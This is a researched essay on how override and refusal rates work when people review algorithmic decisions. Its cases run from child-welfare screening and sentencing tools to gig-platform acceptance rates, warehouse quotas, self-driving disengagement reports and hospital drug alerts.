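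Despite these pressures, Allegheny's staff sometimes overrode the tool. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a period when a glitch caused the software to display some wrong scores. They found that call screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. Kawakami and colleagues' observations suggest that screeners could do this because they had spoken to the caller and might know, for example, that a father whose record had raised the score was in jail and had no contact with the child.

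The glitch shows that staff could resist bad scores, but it doesn't show that they resisted every score they doubted. Rejecting individual scores also didn't lead them to discover the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that they might have found it if the software had given them more information. The county told staff little about how the tool worked, to stop them from manipulating the score. Staff may also have become more compliant over time. The people interviewed for the 2022 study believed they disagreed with the tool less than they once had, partly because they had given up on changing it.

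Some of this compliance may have helped children. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared referrals before and after the tool's introduction:

| | Referrals involving Black children | Referrals involving white children |
|---|---|---|
| Not investigated, but a child entered foster care within six months | 3.0% → 2.7% | 1.5% → 1.2% |
| Investigated, but no allegation substantiated | 24.8% → 20.2% | 21.7% → 17.8% |

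The improvement in the first row came from high-risk referrals, most of which are subject to the default. The gap between the shares of Black and white referrals that the county investigated also narrowed, from 11 percentage points to about 8. Two of the three researchers helped develop the tool, and foster care is an imperfect measure of danger because the county itself seeks the removals. As one screener pointed out, getting involved with a family in itself raises the chance of a removal. Still, judging by the second row, the county is unlikely to have reduced missed cases merely by investigating more families. These figures can't separate the effect of the score from that of the default or the monthly meetings.

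In Douglas County, Colorado, Eiermann and colleagues found that caseworkers rarely changed their decisions to match an algorithm's score. The caseworkers thought the algorithm lacked context, though they did not object in principle to using one. They also discussed cases as a group, which may have made it easier to disagree with the software because no one person had to answer for the decision. The study did not test this explanation.

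### Judges who ignored a tool

Some professionals ignore software without apparent fear. Since July 2020, Pennsylvania judges have received the output of a tool that estimates whether a convicted person will reoffend. For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Pruss interviewed 15 of the state's criminal judges. Only two regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it affecting a decision. One judge did not believe that the county used such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. The state sentencing commission's analysis also found no effect.

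Judges could safely ignore the tool partly because it didn't show them risk scores, which the commission had removed after years of public criticism. If a person's risk was low or high, judges saw only the words "Additional Information", which suggested ordering a background report before sentencing. If a judge skipped the report and the person later committed a crime, the label would not prove that the software had warned of danger, because low-risk people received it too.

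Pruss also found no sign that managers were using the tool to monitor judges. The judges had a strong sense of their own authority, and one said that voters had "elected" a judge, "not a robot". But this independence may not be the main reason they ignored the tool, since most found it useless and many knew little about it. Several liked other risk assessments, so they were not hostile to algorithms in general. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) found that Virginia's judges also often failed to use risk assessments consistently, even though reformers held up the state's system as a national model.

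Closer monitoring would not necessarily have made the Pennsylvania judges more compliant. Pruss cites research by the sociologists Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin, who found that police officers and court staff resisted software most when managers could also use it to watch them. The officers and staff dragged their feet or corrupted the data, and a count of overrides would not include either tactic.

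Elections protect judges from managers but not from voters, who can punish a judge for releasing the wrong person. This may be why the judges in Angelova and colleagues' later study followed more recommendations to detain just before a reelection vote.

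## Penalties for refusing assignments in gig and warehouse work

Couriers are subject to the algorithm's decisions rather than reviewers of them, but some of their refusals still work like overrides. *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), a decision by Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, reports that the delivery company Glovo told Italian inspectors its software considered distance, the courier's vehicle, the cash they were carrying and their phone's battery when it assigned an order. Those factors would not show that a courier's brakes are failing or that a cake won't fit in their bag. Refusing a job for one of these reasons corrects a bad match, whereas refusing it because it pays €3 is only bargaining.

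One way to tell whether a refusal is effectively an override is to ask whether more money would change the worker's mind. A courier who would accept the delivery for double the pay is objecting to the terms of the job, but one who would still decline because the cake wouldn't fit is effectively overriding the assignment. Similarly, a warehouse packer who uses a different box from the one on the screen is overriding the software, while a packer who stops for water is not. But an app may record only that the courier declined, and a scanner only that nobody used it, so a penalty meant for one kind of refusal also discourages the other.

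### How platforms count refusals

The August terms of Uber Pro, Uber's US rewards program, base a driver's acceptance rate on their last 100 "exclusive" requests, which Uber sends to one driver at a time (Uber, 2026). Letting a request expire counts as refusing it. The *cancellation rate* is the number of jobs the driver canceled among the last 100 they accepted. DoorDash, a US delivery company, also bases its acceptance rate on the last 100 offers. A declined offer therefore affects the rate until another 100 offers have arrived, according to DoorDash's *Dasher Ratings Explained*.

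Companies treat dropping a job more severely than declining it. DoorDash sets no minimum acceptance rate, but couriers who complete fewer than 90% of the orders they accept may lose their accounts. This is reasonable up to a point, because the customer and the restaurant are already relying on the courier, and DoorDash excuses emergencies. (The best-known court case about dismissed drivers, which Uber lost on appeal in Amsterdam in 2023, concerned suspected fraud rather than refused jobs.)

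Workers who decline offers mostly lose privileges. Uber Pro has four tiers, and drivers must meet a minimum acceptance rate, among other requirements, to rise above the lowest. In most US cities, drivers in the upper three tiers earn 5% more per trip on most ordinary rides and receive a larger share of exclusive requests. Uber calls these benefits rewards, but a driver who falls to the lowest tier earns 4.8% less for the same trip.

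The required rates vary widely. Uber (2026) announced new tiers for California couriers in June, and DoorDash's *New York City Dasher Rewards Program* sets separate rules for that city:

| Program | Minimum acceptance rate | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Uber rides in New York City, Colorado, Washington and Oregon | 75% to stay above the lowest tier (60% in Denver) | All rewards reserved for higher tiers |
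| Uber Eats in parts of California | 30% for Gold, 50% for Platinum and Diamond | Priority for higher-paying deliveries; from Platinum up, going online at any time without a reservation |
| DoorDash in New York City | 65% for Silver, 85% for Gold and Platinum | Priority for the highest-paying offers; from Gold up, eligibility for a weekly bonus |

Some companies have reduced the penalties for refusing work. Uber (2026) announced in February that it was lowering the acceptance rate needed for Gold status. In most of the US, DoorDash now combines acceptance rate with five other factors, such as punctuality and customer ratings, according to its *Overall Dasher Rating*. An earlier pilot gave acceptance 25 points out of 100 and required 75 for the top tier, according to DoorDash's *How Our Latest Pilot Aims to Make Our Rewards Program Even More*. A courier with full points on everything else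 could have reached that tier with none for acceptance.

Acceptance rates can also determine what workers know about a job before they accept or refuse it. Earlier versions of Uber Pro showed the length and direction of a trip in advance only to higher-tier drivers who accepted enough requests. Drivers who refused too many had less information for judging later requests.

### What a few refusals can cost

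A DoorDash courier in New York City with Gold status, for example, might have accepted 86 of the last 100 offers. If the courier declines two poor offers on Sunday evening, and the two oldest offers, both accepted, drop out of the count, the rate falls to 84%, below the 85% that Gold requires. Couriers must finish the week with Gold or Platinum to receive the weekly bonus, so the second refusal costs the courier the whole bonus unless the rate recovers in time.

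How fast the rate recovers depends on when the courier's earlier refusals occurred. Accepting an offer raises the rate only if the offer that drops out of the calculation was a refusal. If the 14 earlier refusals were spread evenly, one will drop out within about seven offers. If they were the 14 most recent offers before that evening, the courier will have to accept 85 in a row to get back to 85%.

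How much a courier loses by refusing an offer therefore depends on the courier's record. One more refusal has no immediate effect on the bonus at a 95% acceptance rate, but at exactly 85% the courier can lose the whole bonus. In effect, couriers have an allowance of 15 refusals per 100 offers, similar to the limited number of overrides that caseworkers have in Pokharel and colleagues' model, so they should save their refusals for the worst offers.

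Suppose the courier receives 100 offers a week and wants to refuse 25 of them, and the bonus is $60 (an invented figure, since DoorDash changes the amount). To keep Gold, the courier has to accept ten of the unwanted jobs. If each of the ten least bad ones leaves the courier $3 worse off than waiting for something else, accepting them costs $30, which is less than the bonus. DoorDash would record an acceptance rate of 85%, although the courier wanted only 75% of the jobs.

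Real couriers have to make this choice without knowing how much the bonus will be. DoorDash calculates the final amount from the courier's tier at the end of the week, their number of deliveries, the number of other couriers working and the number of orders.

Couriers with Gold status can also "pause" one store, and those with Platinum status up to three. They then receive no offers from those stores, so their acceptance rate doesn't suffer. This lets a courier avoid a restaurant that always keeps people waiting, but only after accepting at least 85% of other offers.

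### Delays and the freedom to log off

The companies' main argument for counting refusals is that refusals delay customers. Uber's *Understanding acceptance and cancellation rates* explains that when drivers decline exclusive requests, riders may wait longer, meals may arrive late and other drivers may have to travel farther. Uber's rules partly fit this explanation, since declining a trip that Uber shows to several drivers at once, through Trip Radar, does not affect a driver's acceptance rate.

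The delay depends on how often drivers refuse. Suppose each refusal takes 15 seconds and every driver is equally likely to accept. If drivers accept 20% of requests, the average rider waits an extra minute. At 50% the extra wait is 15 seconds, and at 85% it is about 3 seconds. Raising a very low acceptance rate therefore helps riders much more than raising a moderate one. Real delays may be longer, because the next driver may be farther away and several drivers in a row may refuse an unattractive job.

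A driver who declines a request at once causes less delay than one who lets it expire, but Uber counts both the same. A company could raise the pay for an unattractive job after a few refusals. If it penalizes the refusals instead, workers bear the consequences of an offer that was too low.

The companies also point out that couriers can choose when to work. DoorDash lets couriers pause the app when they aren't ready for offers, and says they can always decline offers based on their preferences. Pausing helps a courier who needs a rest, but not one who wants to work and objects to a particular job. Couriers who log off may also be unable to return right away. Under Uber's new California program, couriers below Platinum may need to reserve a time in advance unless the area is busy.

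### Deliveroo's ranking in Bologna

In December 2019, three Italian unions sued the delivery company Deliveroo over its shift-booking system. The Bologna court reconstructed the system in an order signed on December 31, 2020 (Tribunale di Bologna, 2021). Every Monday, riders could book shifts for the following week. The 15% with the best statistics could book from 11 a.m., the next 25% from 3 p.m., and the remaining 60% from 5 p.m., when they could choose only from what was left.

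Two figures determined a rider's group. "Reliability" fell if the rider booked a session and did not log in within 15 minutes of its start. "Participation" measured how often the rider was available on Friday, Saturday and Sunday evenings between 8 and 10. One rider, Antonio Prisco, testified that he could book up to 40 hours a week in the first group, 13 to 17 in the second and only one or two in the third. He had dropped from the second group to the third after canceling weekend sessions at short notice, which lowered his reliability from 86% to 81%. These hours are one rider's experience, but Deliveroo's witness agreed that the first group had more choice.

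The court found that the system indirectly discriminated against striking riders because it treated missing a session to strike the same as missing one for a trivial reason. The court applied the same reasoning to riders who were ill or had to care for a child. Deliveroo replied that a striking rider could log in and then refuse every order without affecting the statistics. But riders could log in only from inside their delivery zone, so they would have had to turn up for work to strike.

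Deliveroo also argued that it neither knew nor wanted to know why riders missed sessions. But its witness said that staff corrected the statistics when an accident had stopped a rider from working consecutive shifts or when the site had crashed. The judge concluded that Deliveroo could take reasons into account and had chosen not to in all other cases. Staff could therefore override the score, but the company's rules allowed them to do so only on those two grounds.

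The court ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000 and to publish the ruling on its website. The company had already dropped the system in November 2020. In *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' rider-ranking algorithm*, Lomas quotes a spokesperson who called the system a "historic optional booking model" and said riders were completely free to choose when and where to work.

The ruling is often relevant to acceptance rates, but it did not concern refused orders, which Deliveroo's two figures left out. *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm* (Purificato, 2021) quotes a separate Italian provision, introduced in 2019, that prohibits excluding self-employed riders from a platform or reducing their work opportunities because they did not accept a job. Under a rule like this, giving better offers to couriers who accept more would be hard to defend.

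### The Foodinho decisions

Foodinho, Glovo's Italian subsidiary, also let riders with better scores book shifts first. In 2021, Portolano Cavallo's *Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence* reported that 35% of this "excellence score" depended on working at busy times and 15% on customers' ratings. In June 2021, the data protection authority fined Foodinho €2.6 million. It also ordered the company to check that its algorithms for booking shifts and assigning orders did not discriminate, according to Wikilabour's *Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021 nei confronti di Foodinho s.r.l* (2021). Foodinho challenged the order in court.

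The authority opened a second investigation after Sebastian Galassi, a 26-year-old rider, died in a road accident while making a delivery in Florence in October 2022. Foodinho had closed his account to stop others from using it, and the system automatically sent him a message about the deactivation. The company said an employee had closed the account manually and that the message was a mistake.

By 2023, Foodinho had changed the score. In Florence, 45% of the new score depended on how many orders a rider had delivered in the last 28 days of use, 33% on customers' ratings, 17% on working at busy times and 5% on turning up for booked shifts. The company told the authority that passing an order to another rider did not affect the score and that it never closed accounts because riders declined orders. Its software listed "many reassignments" as a possible reason for blocking a rider, but Foodinho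 said it did not use this reason in Italy and had asked its parent company to switch it off.

Even so, refusing an order could lower a rider's score indirectly, because a rider who refused and waited for the next order made fewer deliveries, and deliveries were the largest part of the score. Foodinho also rescaled the scores within each city, so small differences between riders could have a large effect on who booked first. If the lowest rider had 4 out of 5 and the highest had 5, a rider with 4.2 would end up with 1 and a rider with 4.8 with 4.

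Foodinho could also withdraw a rider's guaranteed pay for a shift if orders had to be reassigned. It argued that this protected customers and didn't reduce anyone's opportunities to work. The second point matters because the Italian rule mentions exclusion and lost work opportunities but not lost pay. The risk of losing guaranteed pay still gives riders a reason to accept orders.

The company denied that it made fully automated decisions. It cited the number of times staff had manually added places to a shift as evidence of "significant" human supervision of the excellence score. Adding places may help riders with low scores find work, but it doesn't involve checking whether a rider's score is fair, so it is a poor measure of human control over the score.

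In November 2024, Italy's privacy authority fined Foodinho €5 million. QuotidianoPiù (2024) reports that the authority found improper use of automated processing in both the rider score and the assignment of orders. According to Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024), the company must also prevent discriminatory uses of scores based on customer feedback. The fine covered other violations too, so the €5 million can't be read as the penalty for unfair scoring alone. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Privacy Supervisor sanctions Foodinho for personal data breaches* reports that, until August 2023, Glovo's app tracked riders' locations even when it was closed.

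### Pace targets and "time off task"

Warehouse workers usually can't decline a task. A handheld scanner shows a picker which item to fetch next, and the employer measures how many items the picker handles per hour. Pickers who think an instruction is wrong may have to stop and search for the item or report a problem. At a target of 100 items an hour, a six-minute stop to report an unstable shelf puts a picker ten items behind.

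Amazon also measures "time off task", when a worker's scanner records no activity. According to documents from its Staten Island warehouse, which Vice published in 2022, workers could get a written warning for 30 minutes off task in a day. They could be fired if they reached 30 minutes on three days within a year, or two hours in a single day. Five six-minute stops to report hazards could therefore be enough for a warning, unless a manager accepted the explanation.

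The Verge reported in 2019 that Amazon had dismissed about 300 full-time workers from a Baltimore warehouse in roughly a year for low productivity. In a letter about the case, Amazon's lawyer wrote that the company's system generated warnings and dismissals automatically, without input from supervisors. Amazon told The Verge that supervisors could override the process. If so, each warning was a recommendation for a supervisor to review, and it would be useful to know how many they canceled.

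Amazon says the main purpose of its "time off task" measure is to find problems with workers' tools, and only secondarily to identify underperforming workers. In June 2021, it announced that it would average the measure over a longer period, so that one bad day would matter less. This change helps a worker who had to deal with an unusual problem, but is less helpful to someone who regularly stops to report hazards, because those stops raise the average.

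France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse company in December 2023, partly over similar measures. It objected that Amazon recorded interruptions so precisely that workers might have to justify every break. Justification would then be one-sided, because workers who keep scanning have nothing to explain. Amazon disputed the findings.

### Warehouse quota laws

California was the first US state to regulate warehouse quotas. Since January 2022, large warehouse employers there have had to give workers a written description of each quota and the penalties for missing it. Employers may not discipline anyone for missing a quota they did not disclose, or one that leaves no time for meal breaks, using the bathroom or following safety rules. Workers who think a quota breaks these rules can ask for their own speed data. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have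 since passed similar laws.

These laws protect a picker who slows down to lift something safely, but not one who slows down because the software has chosen an inefficient route, since no health or safety rule is at stake. The protection also depends on what counts as a quota. In 2024, California's labor commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for 59,017 violations at two warehouses because it had not given workers written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed, arguing that it had no fixed quotas and compared workers' performance with that of their colleagues over a long period.

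Comparing workers with their colleagues can pressure them as much as a fixed target. If managers question the slowest 5% of workers each week, someone will always be in that group, however fast everybody works. Workers also can't know in advance how fast is fast enough, so they may be cautious, like Allegheny County's call screeners.

New York requires more than disclosure of quotas. Since June 2025, large warehouse employers there have also had to assess jobs for injury risks, including a rapid pace. An employer can meet a disclosure rule by writing down a punishing quota, but to complete this assessment it must at least consider whether the pace itself is harmful.

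### Packers who chose a different box

Warehouse workers can also depart from an instruction while carrying out a task. Jiankun Sun and colleagues studied packers at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (2022). Software told the packers which box to use and how to arrange the items in it. They departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages, including by rejecting its choice of box.

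Packers overrode the software for two kinds of reason. Sometimes they had information that the software lacked, such as that a soft item could be squeezed into a smaller space, and so found a better solution. In other cases, the software's arrangement was possible but too difficult or tedious to reproduce, so they took a larger box.

The researchers trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box. For those packages, a new version of the software recommended a larger box from the start. The researchers randomly assigned orders to the old or the new software. Among the packages the model had identified, the new software reduced the share that workers moved to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8%, and it also made packing faster.

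Packers remained free to choose another box, so the lower override rate reflects recommendations that suited them better. A fine for using the wrong box might have reduced overrides just as much, but packers would have spent longer forcing items into boxes that were too small. Packing time is therefore better evidence of an improvement than the override rate. Larger boxes also use more cardboard, so the change is worthwhile only if the time saved is worth more than the extra material.

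Amazon has tried to learn from delivery drivers in a similar way. Drivers often depart from the planned order of stops because they know where to park or when a customer is likely to be in. In 2021, Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released data on 9,184 routes that drivers had taken, and invited researchers to build software that could predict the order of stops on good routes. Such data are useful only if drivers have been free to depart from the plan, because a company that penalizes every departure will mostly record its own plans.

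## Disengagement counts in self-driving car tests

Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads often put a trained driver behind the wheel to watch the software drive and take over if something looks wrong. A *disengagement* is a switch from automated to human driving, and either the car or the driver can start it. It is an override only if the driver starts it. When the car starts it, for instance because a sensor has failed, the software is handing over control, so the driver isn't overruling it.

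### What California counted

From 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies with testing permits to report their disengagements once a year. A disengagement legally counted if the technology detected a failure in itself, or if safety required the test driver to take control immediately, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

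The reports left out a lot of driving. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) lists exclusions for private roads, other states, simulations and cars below Level 3, the lowest level at which the software, not a person, is responsible for watching the road. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" is a Level 2 system, so the reports excluded its miles. Companies also did not have to report disengagements in cars they ran under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service.

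Companies had some freedom to decide which takeovers were required for safety. Google reported 124 disengagements for 2016, or 0.2 per thousand miles, according to BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*. Google said it had not counted the "many thousands" of times a year that its cars switched in and out of automated driving, mostly for routine reasons.

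Google's rate of one disengagement per 5,000 miles implies about 620,000 miles of testing. If there were also 5,000 routine switches (an invented figure), counting them as disengagements would have reduced the average to one per 121 miles.

### How the reports became a ranking

The DMV says it did not design the reports for comparing companies. But they listed both miles and disengagements, so anyone could divide one by the other and rank the companies. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018, news stories compared Uber's goal of 13 miles per intervention with 5,600 miles for Waymo (formerly Google's self-driving project) and 1,250 for General Motors' subsidiary Cruise.

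These figures came from different states and counted different events. Uber's came from internal documents about Arizona, which did not require companies to publish such data. The other two were for California, and Cruise's covered only "safety-related" disengagements, according to an Ars Technica article by Timothy Lee that The Lowdown Blog (2018) reposted.

Even so, Uber was probably well behind. Morris (2017) reported in *Uber Sharply Lags Competition in Self-Driving Progress* that Uber's drivers took over every 0.8 miles during one week of March 2017. To match that rate, Google would have needed about 775,000 switches to manual control in 2016, far more than "many thousands". The ranking may therefore have put the two companies in the right order but greatly exaggerated the gap.

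### What moves the figure

Suppose a company drives 10,000 test miles, half in the suburbs and half downtown. The car gets into a doubtful situation every 50 miles in the suburbs and every 5 miles downtown, and the driver takes over in half of these situations. That makes 1,100 doubtful situations and 550 takeovers. Changing one thing at a time gives:

| Change | Takeovers | Miles per disengagement |
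|---|---|---|
| None | 550 | 18 |
| All the driving is in the suburbs | 100 | 100 |
| Rain doubles the number of doubtful situations | 1,100 | 9 |
| The driver takes over in a tenth of doubtful situations | 110 | 91 |
| Better software halves the number of doubtful situations | 275 | 36 |

Moving to the suburbs or using a less cautious driver improves the figure far more than halving the software's problems.

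In Uber's own data, the distance between interventions varied widely by route. In the week of March 5, 2017, its cars went about 0.67 miles between interventions on Scottsdale Road and 1.3 miles on a loop near Arizona State University. Uber's overall figure fell slightly, from 0.9 miles in late January to 0.8 in March. If Uber had tested only on those two routes, an increase in Scottsdale Road's share of the miles from 47% to 66% would have produced the same decline without any change in the software.

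### Why a driver might wait

If every intervention counts against the program, a driver can improve the score by waiting longer before taking over. For example, suppose a car meets 1,000 doubtful situations in 10,000 miles and would resolve 950 of them within two seconds. A driver who always takes over immediately records 10 miles per disengagement, while one who waits two seconds takes over only 50 times and records 200.

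At 45 mph, however, a car travels 132 feet in two seconds. If that delay leaves too little room to stop in one of the 50 remaining cases, there will be a crash along with the twentyfold improvement.

Engineers may also have a better reason to want drivers to wait. An early takeover ends the experiment before they find out whether the software would have coped. Taking over also carries some risk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described an earlier incident in which an Uber operator steered away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. A company can avoid some of the conflict between safety and testing by letting drivers take over early and then replaying the scene in a simulator.

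### Uber's targets before the Tempe crash

Uber had a numerical goal and a deadline. Internal documents showed that its cars were struggling to meet the target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona, according to a *New York Times* investigation relayed by 12 News. The cars had trouble in construction zones and beside tall vehicles. Staff were also preparing for a visit by the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, who had considered closing the self-driving unit. They wanted to take him on a ride without human intervention, according to the *Times* passage quoted by Boing Boing (2018). Business Insider reported that the ride was planned for April.

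Uber's procedures also made taking over more work than letting the car continue. The NTSB found that after a takeover, a tablet showed two buttons, "Critical" for potentially hazardous situations and "Autonomy" for nonhazardous ones. Operators were supposed to press one if they could, and later report the takeover to a supervisor. This is a mild form of one-sided justification, though it also gave engineers information about what had gone wrong.

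The closest thing to an instruction to wait is a footnote in the NTSB's report, which says that in an emergency Uber expected the operator to intervene "only if circumstances were truly collision-imminent", and not because of a system error or because the software had misidentified an object. But the "Autonomy" button shows that Uber also expected some takeovers when nothing dangerous was happening. There is also no sign that Uber paid operators for intervening less. The operator in the Tempe crash had received a performance reward for late 2017, but Uber told investigators that the criteria for the reward were professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

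### What the investigators found

On the evening of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The radar on a self-driving test car detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision, but the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

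The software recognized the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold off braking for one second in such cases, so that the operator could take over or a false alarm could clear. After that second, it still did not brake hard, because Uber allowed hard braking only to prevent a collision, not to make one less severe.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down toward it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time to prevent the crash.

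The NTSB's *Highway Accident Report* gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. The board also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". Supervisors rarely watched video from the operator-facing cameras, although checks between April 2017 and February 2018 had caught 18 people breaking the phone policy. Uber had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, without experience in that field.

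The intervention target is therefore not a proven cause of the crash. It does not appear in the findings, and an operator who hasn't seen a pedestrian can't be delaying a takeover to protect a score. The crash does reveal another weakness of the metric, because a distracted operator also produces few disengagements. The operator had not taken over in the 19 minutes before the collision, so a count of interventions would have suggested that the software drove well during that time. The NTSB noted that people monitor automation less well when it seldom fails, so an improving score can partly reflect less attentive operators.

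Pressure to show progress may have contributed in other ways. In the autumn of 2017, Uber went from two operators per car to one. According to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*, this meant two operators could log twice as many miles, and a safety driver sent the head of the unit a worried email about the change. Uber told the NTSB that the change let it put more cars on the road, and that the new tablet had made the second person's work simple enough for one operator to do both jobs. The NTSB concluded that the change had removed a safeguard and given the remaining operator more to do.

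It is less clear why Uber turned off emergency braking. Employees and documents cited by Business Insider suggested that it did so partly to give Khosrowshahi a smooth ride. Uber internally measured the miles between "bad experiences" such as harsh braking, according to IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention*. Uber instead told the NTSB that false alarms could trigger extreme maneuvers, and that the radar in Volvo's built-in braking system used the same frequencies as Uber's own. Both accounts could be true. The NTSB found that the braking restrictions had increased the risk, but did not attribute them to the planned ride.

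A manager in Uber's self-driving unit had warned the company about safety days before the crash, as Corbett (2018) reported in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*. Khosrowshahi later told staff "we have screwed up", according to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The person nearest the controls took most of the legal blame, as in Elish's account of the moral crumple zone, although she had also broken a clear rule.

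After the crash, Uber went back to two operators and installed cameras that alert both the operator and a supervisor if the operator looks away for several seconds.

### Tesla's test drivers

In 2024, Business Insider published a clearer account of drivers waiting on purpose, based on Tesla test drivers in a program called Project Rodeo. Some said they were trained to let the car continue after a mistake and to take over only to prevent a crash, because this gave engineers more data. California's disengagement reports didn't cover these cars, so Tesla wasn't protecting a published score. An employer can therefore have a reason to discourage early takeovers even if nobody ranks it by disengagements.

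In a lawsuit filed in 2026 over the supervision of Tesla's test drivers, Javier Medrano, who managed testing in Houston, alleges "severe, systemic safety oversight defects", according to Richman's *Ex-Tesla Manager Labels Self-Driving Car Tests 'Highly Dangerous' In New Lawsuit* (2026). He says he came to supervise 38 operators, although a Tesla executive had set a guideline of 15 per manager, and that Tesla fired him after he reported the problem. These details come from IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology site that summarized Campbell's *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'* (2026).

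Medrano also alleges that he was asleep when one incident began and then gave an operator unsafe instructions that kept the operator at a dangerous scene for an hour. These are one side's claims in a dispute over a dismissal, and they don't show when Tesla told its drivers to intervene. If the claims are true, Tesla had too few managers to check whether drivers were taking over in time, a weakness the NTSB had also found at Uber.

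### Tracking progress within one company

Disengagements can still be useful to the company that records them. If the routes, weather and instructions to drivers stay the same, a fall in takeovers is reasonable evidence that the software has improved. For this reason, Uber was right to record results separately for each route.

Disengagement counts are most reliable when failures are common. Uber's drivers covered over 20,000 miles a week and intervened once every 0.8 miles, or about 25,000 times a week, so chance would typically change the weekly total by less than 1%. A company that averages one disengagement per 5,000 miles would expect only 10 in a year of 50,000 miles, and could easily record 7 one year and 13 the next with identical software.

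The company also has to keep drivers from delaying takeovers. It could count only takeovers where a simulation shows that the car would otherwise have hit something or broken a traffic law. Unnecessary takeovers would then not affect the score, so drivers would have no reason to delay. But the count would depend on how realistic the simulation was, and it would still miss errors that a distracted driver let pass without consequence.

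### California's new rules

California has now dropped disengagement reports. The DMV formally proposed new rules in April 2025, backed replacing the reports in a December revision, and announced the final version on April 28, 2026, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Companies must instead report:

- system failures that lead a test driver to take over;
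- hard braking during tests, on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph;
- "immobilizations", when a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it;
- miles driven.

These requirements, except the one on hard braking, also apply to commercial services. Before this, the DMV learned about stranded robotaxis from social media and the news.

The California DMV wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Commenters had argued that the old rule led companies to report too many routine events. The DMV wanted data on how the technology performed, not on a company's "conservative safety practices". It described the old rule as covering every deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. That is broader than both the legal definition and Google's reading of it. If the DMV and Google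 understood the rule so differently, other companies may also have differed over what it covered.

A precautionary takeover no longer counts against a company, so drivers have one less reason to delay taking over. The braking measure may even encourage them to take over sooner, because it covers only braking in automated mode. But companies now need 50,000 miles of testing with a driver to get a driverless permit for an ordinary car. This requirement gives them a reason to accumulate miles quickly, as Uber did when it removed the second operator.

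The new definition of a system failure could also exclude serious mistakes. It covers malfunctions that prevent the software from driving reliably "on a sustained basis", including when its performance is "degraded or inhibited". Uber's software reported no sensor or system failure on the night it failed to recognize Herzberg as a pedestrian. If an attentive operator had braked in time on a California road, the old rule would have required Uber to report a disengagement. Under the new rule, Uber could argue that there was no malfunction to report, and the operator's braking would not count because it happened in manual mode.

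## What an override rate can and cannot show

Two hypothetical offices each review 1,000 recommendations a month and override 20 of them, an override rate of 2%. In Office A, staff believe that 2% of the recommendations are wrong and override all of them. In Office B, staff believe that 20% are wrong but override only a tenth of those, so 180 people a month receive a decision that the reviewer thought was wrong. California's disengagement counts for self-driving cars had a similar weakness, since a low count could come from good software or an inattentive driver.

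If staff override only when they disagree, the rate does at least set a minimum: both offices must disagree with 2% of recommendations or more. But people sometimes override recommendations they agree with. The full formula is

r = ds + (1 − d)f

where r is the override rate, d is the disagreement rate, s is the share of disagreements that staff act on, and f is the share of recommendations they agree with but override anyway. In Office C, staff agree with everything but change one recommendation in 50 to show their manager that they are paying attention. Here d is 0 and f is 2%, so the override rate is again 2%.

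Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If the rate falls from 4% to 2%, developers may have fixed half of the software's errors, or a manager may have introduced a form that discourages staff from overriding.

### High rates without careful review

Hospital software warns prescribers about allergies, wrong doses and dangerous drug combinations. Each alert recommends changing or canceling an order, and a prescriber who places the order unchanged overrides the alert. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. These rates don't prove that prescribers reviewed the alerts carefully. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that false alarms can make dismissing alerts a habit, so that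 clinicians also miss the useful ones.

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) reviews the medical records behind 382 alerts in a Seoul emergency department. Only 28 of the alerts (7.3%) were relevant to the patient's condition. Doctors overrode 355 (92.9%), almost exactly the share that were irrelevant. Most of these overrides were justified, but the doctors also overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts, which can't be seen by comparing the totals. The researchers chose types of alert that doctors often override, so the figures don't represent all alerts at the hospital.

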